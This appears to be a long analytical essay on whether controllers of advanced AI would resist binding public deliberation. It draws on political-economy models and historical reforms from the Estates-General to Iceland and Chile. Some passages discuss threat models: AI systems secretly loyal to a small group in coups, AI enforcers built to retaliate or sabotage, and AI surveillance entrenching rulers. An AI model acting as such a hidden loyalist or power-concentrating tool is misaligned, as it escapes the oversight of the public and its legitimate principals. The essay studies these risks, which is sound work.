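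In principle, an agreement of this kind could protect a former controller's income and leave everything else open to binding deliberation. The institution upholding it could resist all change except through approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection.

Advanced AI could also make its controllers less willing to bargain. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might desert them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a regime could replace these supporters with loyal AI systems and so remove one of the main causes of coups. A ruler who expects to be safe without an agreement has less reason to make concessions to get one.

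### Bargaining before anyone has won

Timing is central to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which considers a deal between the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share equally would give each country 5,000.

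Both countries would still find an equal split attractive as long as neither had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. Under the same assumptions, a country that was 99 per cent sure of winning would want at least 9,120 units, while its rival would accept little more than 1. A country that was certain to win would have nothing to gain from a deal. A public with no advanced AI of its own would be in the weaker country's position from the start, unless it had some other leverage over the controllers.

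Making the deal early does not guarantee that both sides will keep it. If one of them later becomes confident that it can take nearly everything, sanctions and a bad reputation will no longer deter it. The essay considers several remedies:

- The two sides could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches. Each would have to be able to see what the other was doing, and no single breach could be decisive.
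- Each could hand some decisions to AI systems that would retaliate automatically, or that would damage their own side if it broke the agreement. The other side would still need to check that these systems worked as described.
- They could jointly build an AI-controlled force, strong enough to deter either of them. A human force of that kind would itself be a prize worth capturing, but a jointly designed AI might be tamper-proof and easy to inspect.

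The author is fairly unsure whether these methods would work, but more hopeful than not. Even if they did, the officials in charge might find them too strange to rely on.

An expiry date would make an agreement less risky to sign, because neither side would be bound for ever by a mistake. But whichever side was stronger when the agreement expired could demand better terms, so both might race to be stronger by then. The twenty-year treaty described earlier would have the same weakness.

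GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* points out that the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make agreements in advance, but also means they know little about the conditions those agreements will have to survive. *Law-Following AI 3* nevertheless includes democratic control of AGI among the issues that nations might settle before anyone builds it. Waiting would give them more time to consider the terms, but by then one side might no longer need an agreement.

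### Trade between people with different values

In the bargains discussed so far, both sides want the same thing and have to divide it. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a more promising case in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), in which groups want different things. Suppose that most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation, and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each would get a future close to the best it could imagine.

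Groups can also sometimes share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who have both. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make such trades much easier, because it could find them, negotiate them with little effort and enable "iron-clad contracts" between parties who do not trust each other.

This gives controllers of advanced AI a possible reason to bargain even if they never share the public's values. A controller who wanted great wealth on Earth might lose almost nothing by giving up distant galaxies. But the two sides gain less from bargaining if both always want more resources and have different uses for them. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with shrines to their own god have little to trade, even though their aims look alike.

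Stronger contracts would also make threats more credible. Someone who did not care about animals could commit to mistreating large numbers of them unless people who did care handed over their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out such threats could destroy much of the value of the future, and they are unsure whether any legal system could prevent this.

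The result of bargaining also depends on what each side would have without an agreement. If a few people hold nearly all the power, they can demand most of the gains, and any view that none of them shares may go unrepresented. Trade works best when power is already dispersed, so we cannot rely on trade to disperse power.

### Who builds the enforcer, and what it cannot pay for

If an AI enforces the bargain, each side has to trust whoever builds the AI. Suppose that the controller of the most capable systems offers to give up power in return for an income, and builds the system that will guarantee it. He can be confident of being paid, which removes his half of the commitment problem. But the public would have to rely on a powerful system built by the person who is supposed to step down, and it might be secretly loyal to him. If the public built it instead, he would have the same worry about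 them. A joint project would help only if both sides had experts able to inspect the result, and a controller far ahead of everyone else might be the only one with such experts.

Money may also fail to compensate a ruler who values power itself. In the three-move example, the citizens can offer at most 50. If the ruler values being in charge as much as another 40 a year, he needs 60, so they cannot reach a deal even with perfect enforcement. Advanced AI could raise national income so much that the citizens could easily pay 60, which would be enough for a ruler willing to give up office for some sum of money.

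Someone who values ruling for its own sake might not give it up for any amount of goods. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people want various things for their own sake, including power, and that some want to have more than a rival does. Growth cannot satisfy two people who each want to be more powerful than the other. Someone who wants power might still accept payment in another form of it, as Japan's former lords accepted seats in the upper house. A controller of advanced AI might ask for a permanent veto or a territory of his own, but the deliberation could then no longer decide whatever the agreement reserved for him.

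## Why resist the discussion itself, and not only its outcome?

Olson's coalitions block policies that would cut their income, and Acemoglu and Robinson's rulers block changes that would make them easier to remove. A ruler might also block a public discussion, even an advisory one whose conclusions he could ignore. The discussion would not directly cut his income or make him easier to remove, but a harmless first step can change who decides on the next one. Some people also keep their power partly because nobody raises certain questions.

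### How a welcome reform can lead to an unwelcome one

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study reforms that change who makes later decisions. In one of their examples, an elite rules through an absolute monarchy and could introduce a constitutional one. The middle class would then feel safe enough to invest, which would make the elite richer too. But the middle class would also gain enough power to introduce democracy, and the elite would lose its privileges. Suppose yearly incomes are as follows.

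| Regime | Who can change it | Elite's income | Middle class's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | Elite | 10 | 5 |
| Constitutional monarchy | Middle class | 14 | 8 |
| Democracy | Middle class | 2 | 12 |

The elite has to reason backwards from the last step:

1. Once there is a democracy, the middle class has what it wants and changes nothing.
2. Under a constitutional monarchy, the middle class would gain 4 a year by introducing democracy, so it does this after a year.
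3. Under an absolute monarchy, the elite is therefore choosing between 10 every year and 14 for one year followed by 2 every year after that.

An elite that cares about the future refuses the constitutional monarchy, even though both it and the middle class would be better off if they could stop there. The commitment problem arises again because nobody could enforce a promise by the middle class to go no further.

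A more patient elite is more likely to refuse the reform, because it gives more weight to what it would lose in the second step, to democracy. With these numbers, it refuses if it values next year's income at more than a third of this year's. Olson's stationary bandit, by contrast, becomes more accommodating the longer he expects to rule. If the middle class might be content with a constitutional monarchy, even a very patient elite would accept the reform as long as it thought the chance of democracy was below one in three.

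The elite can safely grant a first reform if the people it empowers fear what would follow a second. Suppose the middle class expects that democracy would soon pass power to the poor, whose taxes would leave the middle class with only 3 a year. It would then rather keep its 8 under the constitutional monarchy, so the elite could grant that reform without fear that it would lead to democracy. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin prove a general version of this result, in which an arrangement lasts because the alternatives people would prefer would not last.

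The same reasoning can explain why a power-holder would refuse even advisory deliberation. An advisory assembly, like the public-input exercises that some AI developers have run, may give him information and make his decisions look fairer. But it also brings people together and gives them a claim to speak for the public, which might help them demand a binding say. Whether he refuses depends on how likely he thinks that demand is.

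### Keeping a question off the agenda

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that researchers who looked only at who won open disputes were missing much of how power works. In a passage quoted in Salt Lake Community College's *The Nature of Political Power*, they describe a person, A, who strengthens values and procedures that confine public debate to issues that are "comparatively innocuous to A". This keeps other people from raising issues that could seriously hurt A. The "second face" of power in Moe's New Orleans study comes from this essay.

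Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this *nondecision-making*. Their example is a study of a small American town that its researchers named Springdale. The school administrators there had serious complaints but never raised them, so nobody ruled against them. They kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that most of its leaders were not professionals, and that by tradition it settled every issue by unanimous vote.

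Nondecisions are hard to study because nobody can observe a decision that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can still find the unspoken grievance and study the customs and rules that keep it unspoken. They added that if the grievance does become a public issue, the people in power are likely to start using those customs and rules openly against it. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, was not persuaded that the concept of a nondecision had become a useful tool, partly because it does not separate issues that somebody has covertly suppressed from issues that a society's general habits keep out of view. That distinction matters for judging motives. If no government has ever asked its citizens who should own the Moon, somebody may want the question avoided, or nobody may have thought it urgent.

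Still, the idea gives a power-holder a reason to dislike discussion regardless of its outcome. A long public debate about values is meant to raise questions that ordinary politics leaves alone. Someone who benefits when those questions go unasked loses something as soon as people start asking them. He could also allow the debate but choose its questions himself.

Incumbents sometimes give up that option. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community voted unanimously to create a permanent council of randomly selected citizens, which chooses the topics for a series of citizens' assemblies. The politicians must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain why they reject any of them. They gave up some control of the agenda but kept the final decision.

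### The Estates-General of 1789

The best-known case of an advisory body that took over is the Estates-General, which Louis XVI of France convened in 1789 because he had run out of money. It represented the clergy, the nobility and everyone else, known as the Third Estate. By law, its deputies could only advise the king. When the Estates had last met, in 1614, they presented their complaints and went home. Louis had also tried a smaller body of his own choosing, the Assembly of Notables, in 1787, but he dismissed it when it would not endorse his new taxes.

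Traditionally the three estates met separately and had one vote each, so the clergy and nobility could outvote the Third Estate. Louis allowed the Third Estate twice as many deputies as before but did not settle whether deputies would vote individually, and the extra deputies mattered only if they did. The Estates met in May and argued about this for six weeks. On 17 June the Third Estate declared itself the National Assembly. It also declared the existing taxes illegal but authorised their payment for as long as the Assembly sat, so the king could not dissolve it without risking his revenue.

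Louis declared these acts void on 23 June, and four days later he told the other two estates to join the new Assembly. He brought troops towards Paris but withdrew them after a crowd stormed the Bastille on 14 July. In August the Assembly began to abolish the nobles' feudal privileges. A later assembly abolished the monarchy in September 1792.

This closely matches the three-step example. Louis allowed a discussion he expected to gain from, and it changed who decided what came next. A ruler who knew this history would have good reason to be wary of advisory bodies, although the deputies of 1614 and the Notables of 1787 had not taken power. Louis could not send the Estates home in 1789 because he still needed the money, and bread was so expensive that Paris was close to revolt. Advisory bodies seem most dangerous to rulers who need something from them.

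### Electoral reform in Canada, New Zealand and Britain

Modern governments have several times asked outsiders to reconsider how elections work. These cases are good tests of the objection because the politicians who receive the advice won their seats under the rules it might replace. All the cases here began with first-past-the-post, under which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, so a party can take most of the seats with a minority of the votes.

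Under this system, the Liberal Party of British Columbia lost the Canadian province's 1996 election to the New Democratic Party despite winning more votes, and it promised to look at reform. In 2001 it won 77 of the 79 seats with 57 per cent of the vote. *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia* (Pilon, 2010) argues that by then many Liberals had lost interest. Premier Gordon Campbell still kept the promise. His government created a citizens' assembly of 160 members in April 2003, and in October 2004 the assembly recommended the single transferable vote, according to Elections BC. With the single transferable vote, voters rank the candidates in districts that elect several members each, and parties' shares of the seats come closer to their shares of the vote.

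The proposal then went to a referendum. To bind the government, it needed at least 60 per cent of the valid votes across the province and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) reports that the proposal won a majority in 77 districts but only 57.69 per cent of the vote, so it failed.

Pilon regards the threshold as part of a pattern of obstruction. He found no compelling legal or historical precedent for it, and reports that many observers saw it as Campbell's concession to strong opponents in his own cabinet. Delays left about six months to publicise the proposal. The government had spent $5.5 million on the assembly but set aside $800,000 for advertising and communication on the referendum. In one poll the month before the vote, nearly half of respondents said they knew "nothing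 at all" about the single transferable vote. Neither main party took a public position, although reports from the campaign suggested that both were speaking against the change on people's doorsteps.

Other scholars of the assembly, R. Kenneth Carty, André Blais and Patrick Fournier, deny that the government designed these measures to ensure defeat. Campbell's later conduct partly supports their view. He held a second referendum because of the narrow result and voters' lack of knowledge, according to Shouldice's *Will History Repeat Itself in BC-STV Referendum?* (2009), although he kept the 60 per cent threshold. A premier who only wanted to defeat the proposal could have stopped after the first referendum. According to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, 39.1 per cent voted for the proposal in 2009, and 38.7 per cent supported proportional representation in 2018. The threshold therefore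 blocked a change that most voters wanted in 2005, but made no difference in 2009, when most rejected it.

The threshold made no difference in Ontario either. The province's assembly of 103 citizens voted 94 to 8 for a mixed member proportional system, according to a speech in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *38th Parliament, 2nd Session* (2007). This system combines district members with extra members from party lists so that each party's share of seats matches its share of the vote. The Government of Ontario's *Electoral System Referendum Act, 2007* (2007) again required 60 per cent of the votes, and majorities in at least 64 districts. If the proposal met both thresholds, the next government had to introduce a bill by the end of 2008, but the Act did not oblige anyone to pass it. IRPP's *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation* reports that only 36.9 per cent voted for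 the change. According to unofficial totals in the Wellington Advertiser, the existing system won in 102 of 107 districts.

New Zealand's politicians tried harder to avoid reform and failed. *Electoral System Reviews in New Zealand, Britain and Canada* (Lundberg, 2007) describes how a Labour government set up a royal commission of mostly non-partisan experts in 1985, which surprised many people by recommending a mixed member proportional system. In 1987 the Labour leader, David Lange, promised a referendum during a television debate, possibly because he misread his notes, and broke the promise after winning the election. The rival National Party used the broken promise against him, won in 1990 and then had to hold a referendum itself. It offered voters five systems instead of two, which Lundberg considers an attempt at sabotage. Only about 15 per cent of voters supported the existing system,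 and the commission's proposal easily beat the other alternatives. The proposal won again in a binding referendum in 1993, with almost 54 per cent of the vote.

In Britain, the Labour Party promised a referendum on the voting system in its 1997 manifesto. After winning the election, it appointed a commission led by Lord Jenkins and made up largely of former politicians. The commission's proposal kept most members of parliament in single-member districts and would probably have suited Labour well. Many Labour politicians still opposed it, some because they did not want to share power and others because they might lose their own seats when the districts changed. The government never held the referendum.

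| Proposal | Vote in favour | Vote required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1993 | About 54% | Simple majority | Adopted |
| British Columbia, 2005 | 57.7% | 60%, and most districts | Not adopted |
| British Columbia, 2009 | 39.1% | 60%, and most districts | Not adopted |
| Ontario, 2007 | 36.9% | 60%, and most districts | Not adopted |
| Britain, after 1997 | No vote held | None set | Not adopted |

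New Zealand adopted its reform with a smaller share of the vote than British Columbia's proposal won when it failed in 2005. Both results would have been reversed if the two places had swapped thresholds. So the incumbents' choice of threshold can decide whether a reform happens, but only when the public is closely divided or mildly in favour.

It is also striking that these governments agreed to a review at all. Lundberg points out that each of the parties had suffered under first-past-the-post, and he draws on the political scientist Richard Katz to explain why a party might let others rewrite electoral rules under which it is winning. It may expect to lose under those rules one day, or it may misjudge what the reform would do or what the public wants. Lundberg concludes that governments should not assume they can keep control of electoral reform once outsiders are considering it. He thinks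 the public took the New Zealand and British Columbian proposals more seriously because the people who wrote them were independent of the parties.

### Iceland's draft constitution

After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, a new left-wing government decided the country needed a new constitution. Icelanders elected 25 people from 522 candidates to write one. The Supreme Court annulled the election over procedural faults, so parliament appointed the same people to a Constitutional Council instead. They published drafts online, took comments from the public and delivered a complete text in July 2011.

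The draft would have created economic and political losers. It declared that natural resources not privately owned belonged to the nation, which worried the owners of fishing quotas. It also gave every vote equal weight, which would have weakened rural districts, because they elected more members of parliament than their populations justified. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, with turnout of about 49 per cent, about two-thirds of voters wanted parliament to base a new constitution on the draft.

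Under the existing constitution, parliament had to approve any amendment twice, with an election in between. Opposition parties spoke against the bill at length, and parliament never held a final vote before the election of April 2013. That election returned the Independence Party and the Progressive Party to power. They had governed for most of the years before the crash and had both opposed the draft, and they did not pursue it.

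Parliament did pass a temporary rule for amending the constitution more quickly, but it lapsed unused in 2017. It required a two-thirds majority in parliament, then a referendum with "yes" votes from at least 40 per cent of all eligible voters. In the 2012 referendum, about a third of the electorate had voted for the draft.

The politicians who convened this process were mostly not the ones who ended it. The government that began it had come to power because the old order had failed, and had less reason than its predecessors to protect the old rules. Incumbents may therefore be most willing to reopen a constitution just after replacing someone else. The process then has to finish before the previous incumbents recover.

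### When office was not at stake

After the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron of France convened 150 randomly chosen citizens in 2019 to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. In June 2020 they delivered 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on company dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. His ministers and parliament weakened or dropped many of the others. When the citizens met again in early 2021, they rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

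None of these proposals threatened Macron's position or the rules that had put him in office. A motorway speed limit is unpopular with drivers and a dividend tax is unpopular with investors, which are ordinary reasons for a politician to hesitate. So when incumbents neglect proposals that would reduce their power, they might have neglected some of them anyway. Not every ignored recommendation is evidence for the political-loser hypothesis.

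Ireland is the usual example of a government that acts on what citizens recommend. Its Convention on the Constitution, which sat from 2012 to 2014, had 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. It recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters agreed in a 2015 referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended letting parliament legalise abortion, and 66 per cent of voters approved this in 2018. Many politicians found both questions awkward, and some were glad that citizens had discussed them first.

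But the same Convention reviewed how Ireland elects its parliament. It wanted to keep the existing system but recommended that each district elect at least five members. Larger districts would make it easier for small parties and independents to win seats from large parties. The government did not accept this, and districts continued to elect between three and five members. This comparison is more useful than one between countries, because the body, the government and the public were the same. It is still only one pair of decisions, and district size attracted far less public interest than marriage did.

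When surveyed, Belgian politicians also objected mainly to sharing the power to decide, and much less to being advised. *Sortition, its Advocates and its Critics*, by Vincent Jacquet, Christoph Niessen and Min Reuchamps, reports a survey of Belgian citizens and members of parliament about choosing political representatives by lot. Most of the politicians were opposed if the randomly chosen body would have more than a consultative role, though those on the left were more open to a chamber that mixed elected and randomly chosen members. The politicians might sincerely believe that elected people make better decisions, and what they say in a survey may differ from what they would do under pressure.

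### Giving up office and keeping control

Incumbents can also fail to stop a formal reform and still keep most of what they had. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* (2008), distinguish legal power, which comes from institutions such as elections, from de facto power, which rests on wealth, force or organisation. When a reform takes legal power from an elite, the elite can respond by investing more in de facto power, for example by bribing politicians, taking over a party or paying for armed groups. Members of an elite are few and already organised, so by Olson's logic they find this easier than the majority does. In the model behind the paper, this investment can leave economic institutions the same under democracy as under dictatorship.

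Their main example is the American South after the Civil War. The war ended slavery and freedmen gained the vote, but the planters kept their land. The historian Jonathan Wiener followed 236 wealthy planter families in western Alabama from 1850. Of these, 110 were still in the elite in 1860, and 101 were in 1870, after the war. Of the 25 largest landowners in 1870, 18 came from families in the 1860 elite.

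The planters rebuilt their control. In 1865, Alabama made it a crime to be without work or to "entice" a worker away from his employer, so labourers could not easily bargain or leave. The Ku Klux Klan terrorised Black workers into staying on the plantations. After federal troops withdrew in 1877, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from most Black citizens and many poor white ones. The Southern economy still relied on large farms and cheap, uneducated labour. Income per person fell from about 70 per cent of the national average before the war to about half, and stayed there until the 1940s.

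The Republican congressman George Washington Julian had warned of this at the time, asking what use it would be to abolish slavery if "the old agricultural basis of aristocratic power" survived. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly conclude that a democratic reform works only if someone also limits the elite's de facto power, either directly or by removing the source of income that makes control worth having. Both eventually happened in the South. Machines replaced cotton pickers in the 1950s, as Black workers were leaving for the North, so the planters had less to gain from holding people on the land. The civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 then made it much harder for them to control elections.

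This evidence is good on persistence but less clear on motive. The planters wanted cheap labour, and political control was largely a means to get it, so they were protecting their income at least as much as their power. The case is also extreme, because the losing side had a great deal of land and was willing to kill.

Outgoing rulers sometimes write the new rules themselves. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that about two-thirds of the countries that have moved from dictatorship to democracy since the Second World War began democratic life under a constitution that the old regime wrote. Such constitutions tend to protect the old elite from prosecution and heavy redistribution, and they found that these democracies redistribute less.

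Chile shows how rules written by a regime can outlast it. General Augusto Pinochet's regime wrote a constitution in 1980, lost a referendum on his rule in 1988 and handed over the presidency in 1990. Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998. Several senators were appointed, not elected, and each electoral district chose two members, which helped the right-wing parties that usually came second. The elected governments needed large majorities to change any of this. They removed the appointed senators in 2005 but did not replace the two-member districts until 2015.

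Terms like these may also persuade a ruler to leave. They give him something that his successors cannot easily take back, which partly solves the commitment problem. Without them, Pinochet might have tried to ignore the result of the referendum. But the terms also prevented Chilean voters from fully deciding how their country was run for another generation.

### Forms of resistance

The methods incumbents use can be ordered by when they become available, from before a deliberation starts to after its conclusions become law.

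1. *Refusal.* The power-holder does not convene the body and stops others from doing so. Every assembly described here exists because somebody agreed to it, so these cases can't show how often incumbents refuse.
2. *Narrow remit.* The power-holder convenes the body but chooses its questions or limits its answers. The political scientist Iain McLean summarised the Jenkins commission's instructions as an order to find the smallest change that reformers would barely accept, as Lundberg reports.
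3. *High threshold.* The body may recommend anything, but its proposal takes effect only with more support than an ordinary law or election needs.
4. *Neglect.* The power-holder delays, spends little on telling people about the proposal, or lets it lapse without ever voting against it.
5. *Capture.* The change becomes law, and the people who opposed it take control of how it works, through money, violence or the drafting of the details.

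An incumbent that fails with one method can try a later one, as New Zealand's main parties did when they could no longer avoid a referendum and complicated the ballot instead. Milder methods are also easier to defend in public. An incumbent can argue that a narrow remit helps amateurs finish on time, that a high threshold protects minorities from sudden changes, or that a government should ignore bad advice. One test of an incumbent's sincerity is whether it applies the same standard to rules that suit it. British Columbia's government required 60 per cent support to replace first-past-the-post, but not to keep it.

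## What do the two accounts predict for controllers of advanced AI?

The two theories predict less about controllers of advanced AI than the objection claims. Both give a controller a reason to refuse a discussion that could reduce his income or control, unless he would keep nearly everything he values even if it went against him, but no reason to stop a discussion that threatens neither. Competition between controllers could give them a reason to refuse even an otherwise harmless discussion, while a working democracy could make it hard for any of them to refuse.

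### A small group with a large share

The controllers would find it easy to organise. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, estimates that dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. It describes their dealings as very likely a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a side that cheats gains once but can expect to lose more when the others stop cooperating. By Olson's reasoning, people in such a small group can see who keeps to a bargain, and each gets a large share of any joint gain.

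The notes also describe a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. They would be more tempted to free-ride, but 20 companies could still act together much more easily than several billion citizens.

How much damage the controllers would tolerate depends on F, their share of total income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers an economy in which AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. It expects labour's share of income to fall steeply. Labour is spread widely because everyone has one brain, whereas a few people can accumulate capital without limit. The paper cites estimated Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies, where 0 means everyone has the same amount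 and 1 means one person has everything. It expects ownership of AI to be more concentrated than ownership of capital in general, because training a leading model is expensive and a firm can copy software almost instantly onto whatever hardware is available.

Whoever commands the best model will not necessarily be richest. In their framework, production needs both thinking and physical equipment. Once AI can supply the thinking, equipment such as computer chips and robots becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises towards 100 per cent. A company that trained the best model but rented its chips might therefore have a fairly small F. A government or company that also owned the data centres and robots could become an encompassing organisation in Olson's sense, which would limit the damage it was willing to do for its own gain.

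But Olson's limit applies only to losses of income. His stationary bandit protected the farmers because he wanted a share of their crops. If people's work no longer adds to total income, neglecting them no longer reduces it, so the limit does not protect them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies living on AI revenue would lose their incentive to invest in people, because schools and salaries would no longer bring them a return. AI could thus give its controllers a more encompassing interest while making that interest less of a protection for everyone else.

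A large share of income also gives controllers no reason to hand over control, since they would lose that share by doing so. So on Olson's account, controllers would resist a tax or a transfer of ownership but would not object to a debate that did not affect their income. The long reflection could not easily avoid affecting their income, because one question it is meant to answer is who should own the resources of space.

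### Would AI make its controllers harder to remove?

In the political-loser model, a ruler's choice depends heavily on how entrenched he is. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why AI might increase entrenchment. Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and army, which has given citizens some influence even over dictators. Soldiers can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt, so a government cannot treat them, or the people they come from, too badly. AI could take over much of this work. If its controllers can keep it obedient, it will not build its own power base, as officials do, or refuse an order out of conviction. It could also help a government predict protests and stop them before they grow.

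The best evidence that AI already helps governments in this way comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether local police buy facial-recognition AI after unrest, and whether it works. The study matched news reports of unrest to government purchasing records, covering 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million contracts between 2013 and 2019 (Dizikes, 2023, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*). When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

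Fast economic growth, for example, might lead to both more protests and more purchases in some places. Beraja and colleagues therefore predicted unrest from local weather, which affects whether people protest on a particular day, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The predicted unrest was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

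It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces unrest, because police buy more of it where they have had trouble. The researchers found that weather that usually makes unrest more likely had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference, so the result is probably not just due to these prefectures being richer or more modern. Still, Dizikes notes that the researchers admit they could not estimate the effect on unrest directly. They also do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

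Police agencies that bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards desk jobs. This fits the argument that AI makes governments less dependent on people who could refuse orders. But the evidence is about one fairly narrow technology and local unrest, and a challenge to a national leader might go differently.

The Chinese case also differs from the 2006 model, in which Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that a useful change weakens the ruler who allows it, as the Austrian emperor feared a railway would. Facial recognition seems to have strengthened the government that bought it. The purchases also helped the industry, since companies produced about 49 per cent more software within two years of their first contract with police in an area of recent unrest. The model predicts that a ruler will always welcome a change that both raises output and makes him safer. Under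 the model, then, controllers have no reason to hold back AI itself, but they might resist political change.

AI would entrench whoever commands it, and that may not be today's leader. It might be a small group whose AI systems are secretly loyal to it, as in the AI-enabled coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A president with an army of robots need not fear a mutiny by soldiers, but he does have to worry about the few engineers who could change whom the robots obey. Until he can rule that out, he may be only moderately secure, and the 2006 model predicts that moderately secure rulers block the most.

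### Rents without workers

AI would probably raise political rents too. *The Intelligence Curse* compares a state funded by AI revenue to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil rather than from its people's work. Oil supplies about 75 per cent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30 per cent in Norway. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD state in 2022, and Drago and Laine expect that share to grow as AI companies take over work that people do now.

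In the 2006 model, a ruler with high rents from office is more likely to block change. For a government deciding whether to hold a deliberation, AI revenue would be such a rent, and it could be very large. The comparison fits a company less well, because its executives could lose their authority while its shareholders kept their dividends.

In the model, a skilled workforce makes rulers more willing to accept change, but it would no longer have that effect if AI did the work. This is the weakest part of the comparison, because education made little difference to reform in the study of 102 countries.

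Rulers who collect high rents can treat their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies, and Oman especially, to build welfare states.

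Drago and Laine doubt that this would happen under advanced AI. A ruler could withdraw the concessions once the danger had passed, and AI surveillance and autonomous drones might stop the danger from arising. Oman's example is also limited because its people received clinics and schools while the sultan kept his power.

### Why a secure controller might still refuse

If AI does entrench its controllers, the 2006 model seems to count against the objection. In that model, the most entrenched rulers accept change because they would still be safe afterwards, so equally safe controllers would presumably accept deliberation too.

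But a railway could weaken those rulers only indirectly, whereas binding deliberation can, by design, remove even a controller who would have been very hard to overthrow.

A simple calculation shows the difference. It is an illustration that extends the idea behind the model and does not come from Acemoglu and Robinson, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a controller is certain to keep control if he refuses to deliberate, and count his present position as worth 1. His choice then depends on three quantities:

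- s is his chance of keeping control if he holds the deliberation.
- g is what control would be worth to him afterwards. It is a little above 1 if deliberation would bring him useful advice or more cooperation from the public.
- ℓ is the value of what he would have left if he lost control.

He accepts if

s × g + (1 − s) × ℓ ≥ 1.

| Deliberation | s | g | ℓ | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
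| Advisory | 1 | 1.01 | Any | 1.01 | Accepts |
| Binding, with nothing left after a loss | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.84 | Refuses |
| Binding, with most of his position protected | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 1.02 | Accepts |
| Advisory, with a 2 per cent risk of losing control | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.99 | Refuses |
| Binding, with punishment after a loss | 0.8 | 1.05 | −1 | 0.64 | Refuses |

A secure controller loses nothing by allowing advisory deliberation, so he accepts it for even a small benefit. He refuses binding deliberation if losing control would leave him with nothing, even though the deliberation would make control more valuable. To accept a one-in-five chance of losing control, he would have to be left with at least four-fifths of the value of his present position after a loss. Otherwise g, the value of control after deliberation relative to his present position, would have to be much higher.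 If a loss left him with nothing, g would have to be at least 1.25, and it is hard to see how a discussion could add a quarter to the value of a position that already brings him most of what he wants.

A controller might refuse even advisory deliberation if it could get out of hand, as it did for Louis XVI. If the benefit were only 1 per cent, he would refuse when the risk of losing everything was much above 1 per cent. He would tolerate a risk of about 9 per cent if he expected to keep 0.9. A controller who, unlike Louis, needed nothing from an assembly could dismiss it more easily, so he would have less to fear from convening one.

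The value of ℓ would differ widely between controllers. A company founder who trusted the courts might expect to stay very rich after losing his authority. An elected leader expects to leave office eventually, and usually does so safely. A group that had taken power in a coup might face prison, so the last row gives ℓ a negative value. With those numbers, the group would need to be almost 98 per cent sure of keeping control before it accepted deliberation. An enforceable settlement would raise ℓ for any of these controllers, and that could matter more than persuading them that the deliberation would probably go their way.

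The most secure controllers may resist hardest when a reform could transfer their authority. Suppose that refusing to hold the deliberation gave a controller a one-in-five chance of losing everything in a coup, and that holding it would remove this danger. Refusing would then be worth 0.8 to him instead of 1, so he would accept the binding deliberation worth 0.84 that a secure controller refuses.

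A controller who is very secure because his AI systems are stronger than everyone else's combined also faces an obstacle before the delegates meet. Nobody could enforce the delegates' vote against him until he gave another body powerful systems of its own, which would make him less secure whatever they decided. Keeping control of AI off the agenda would only partly reassure him, because whoever commanded the new systems might later use them for another purpose.

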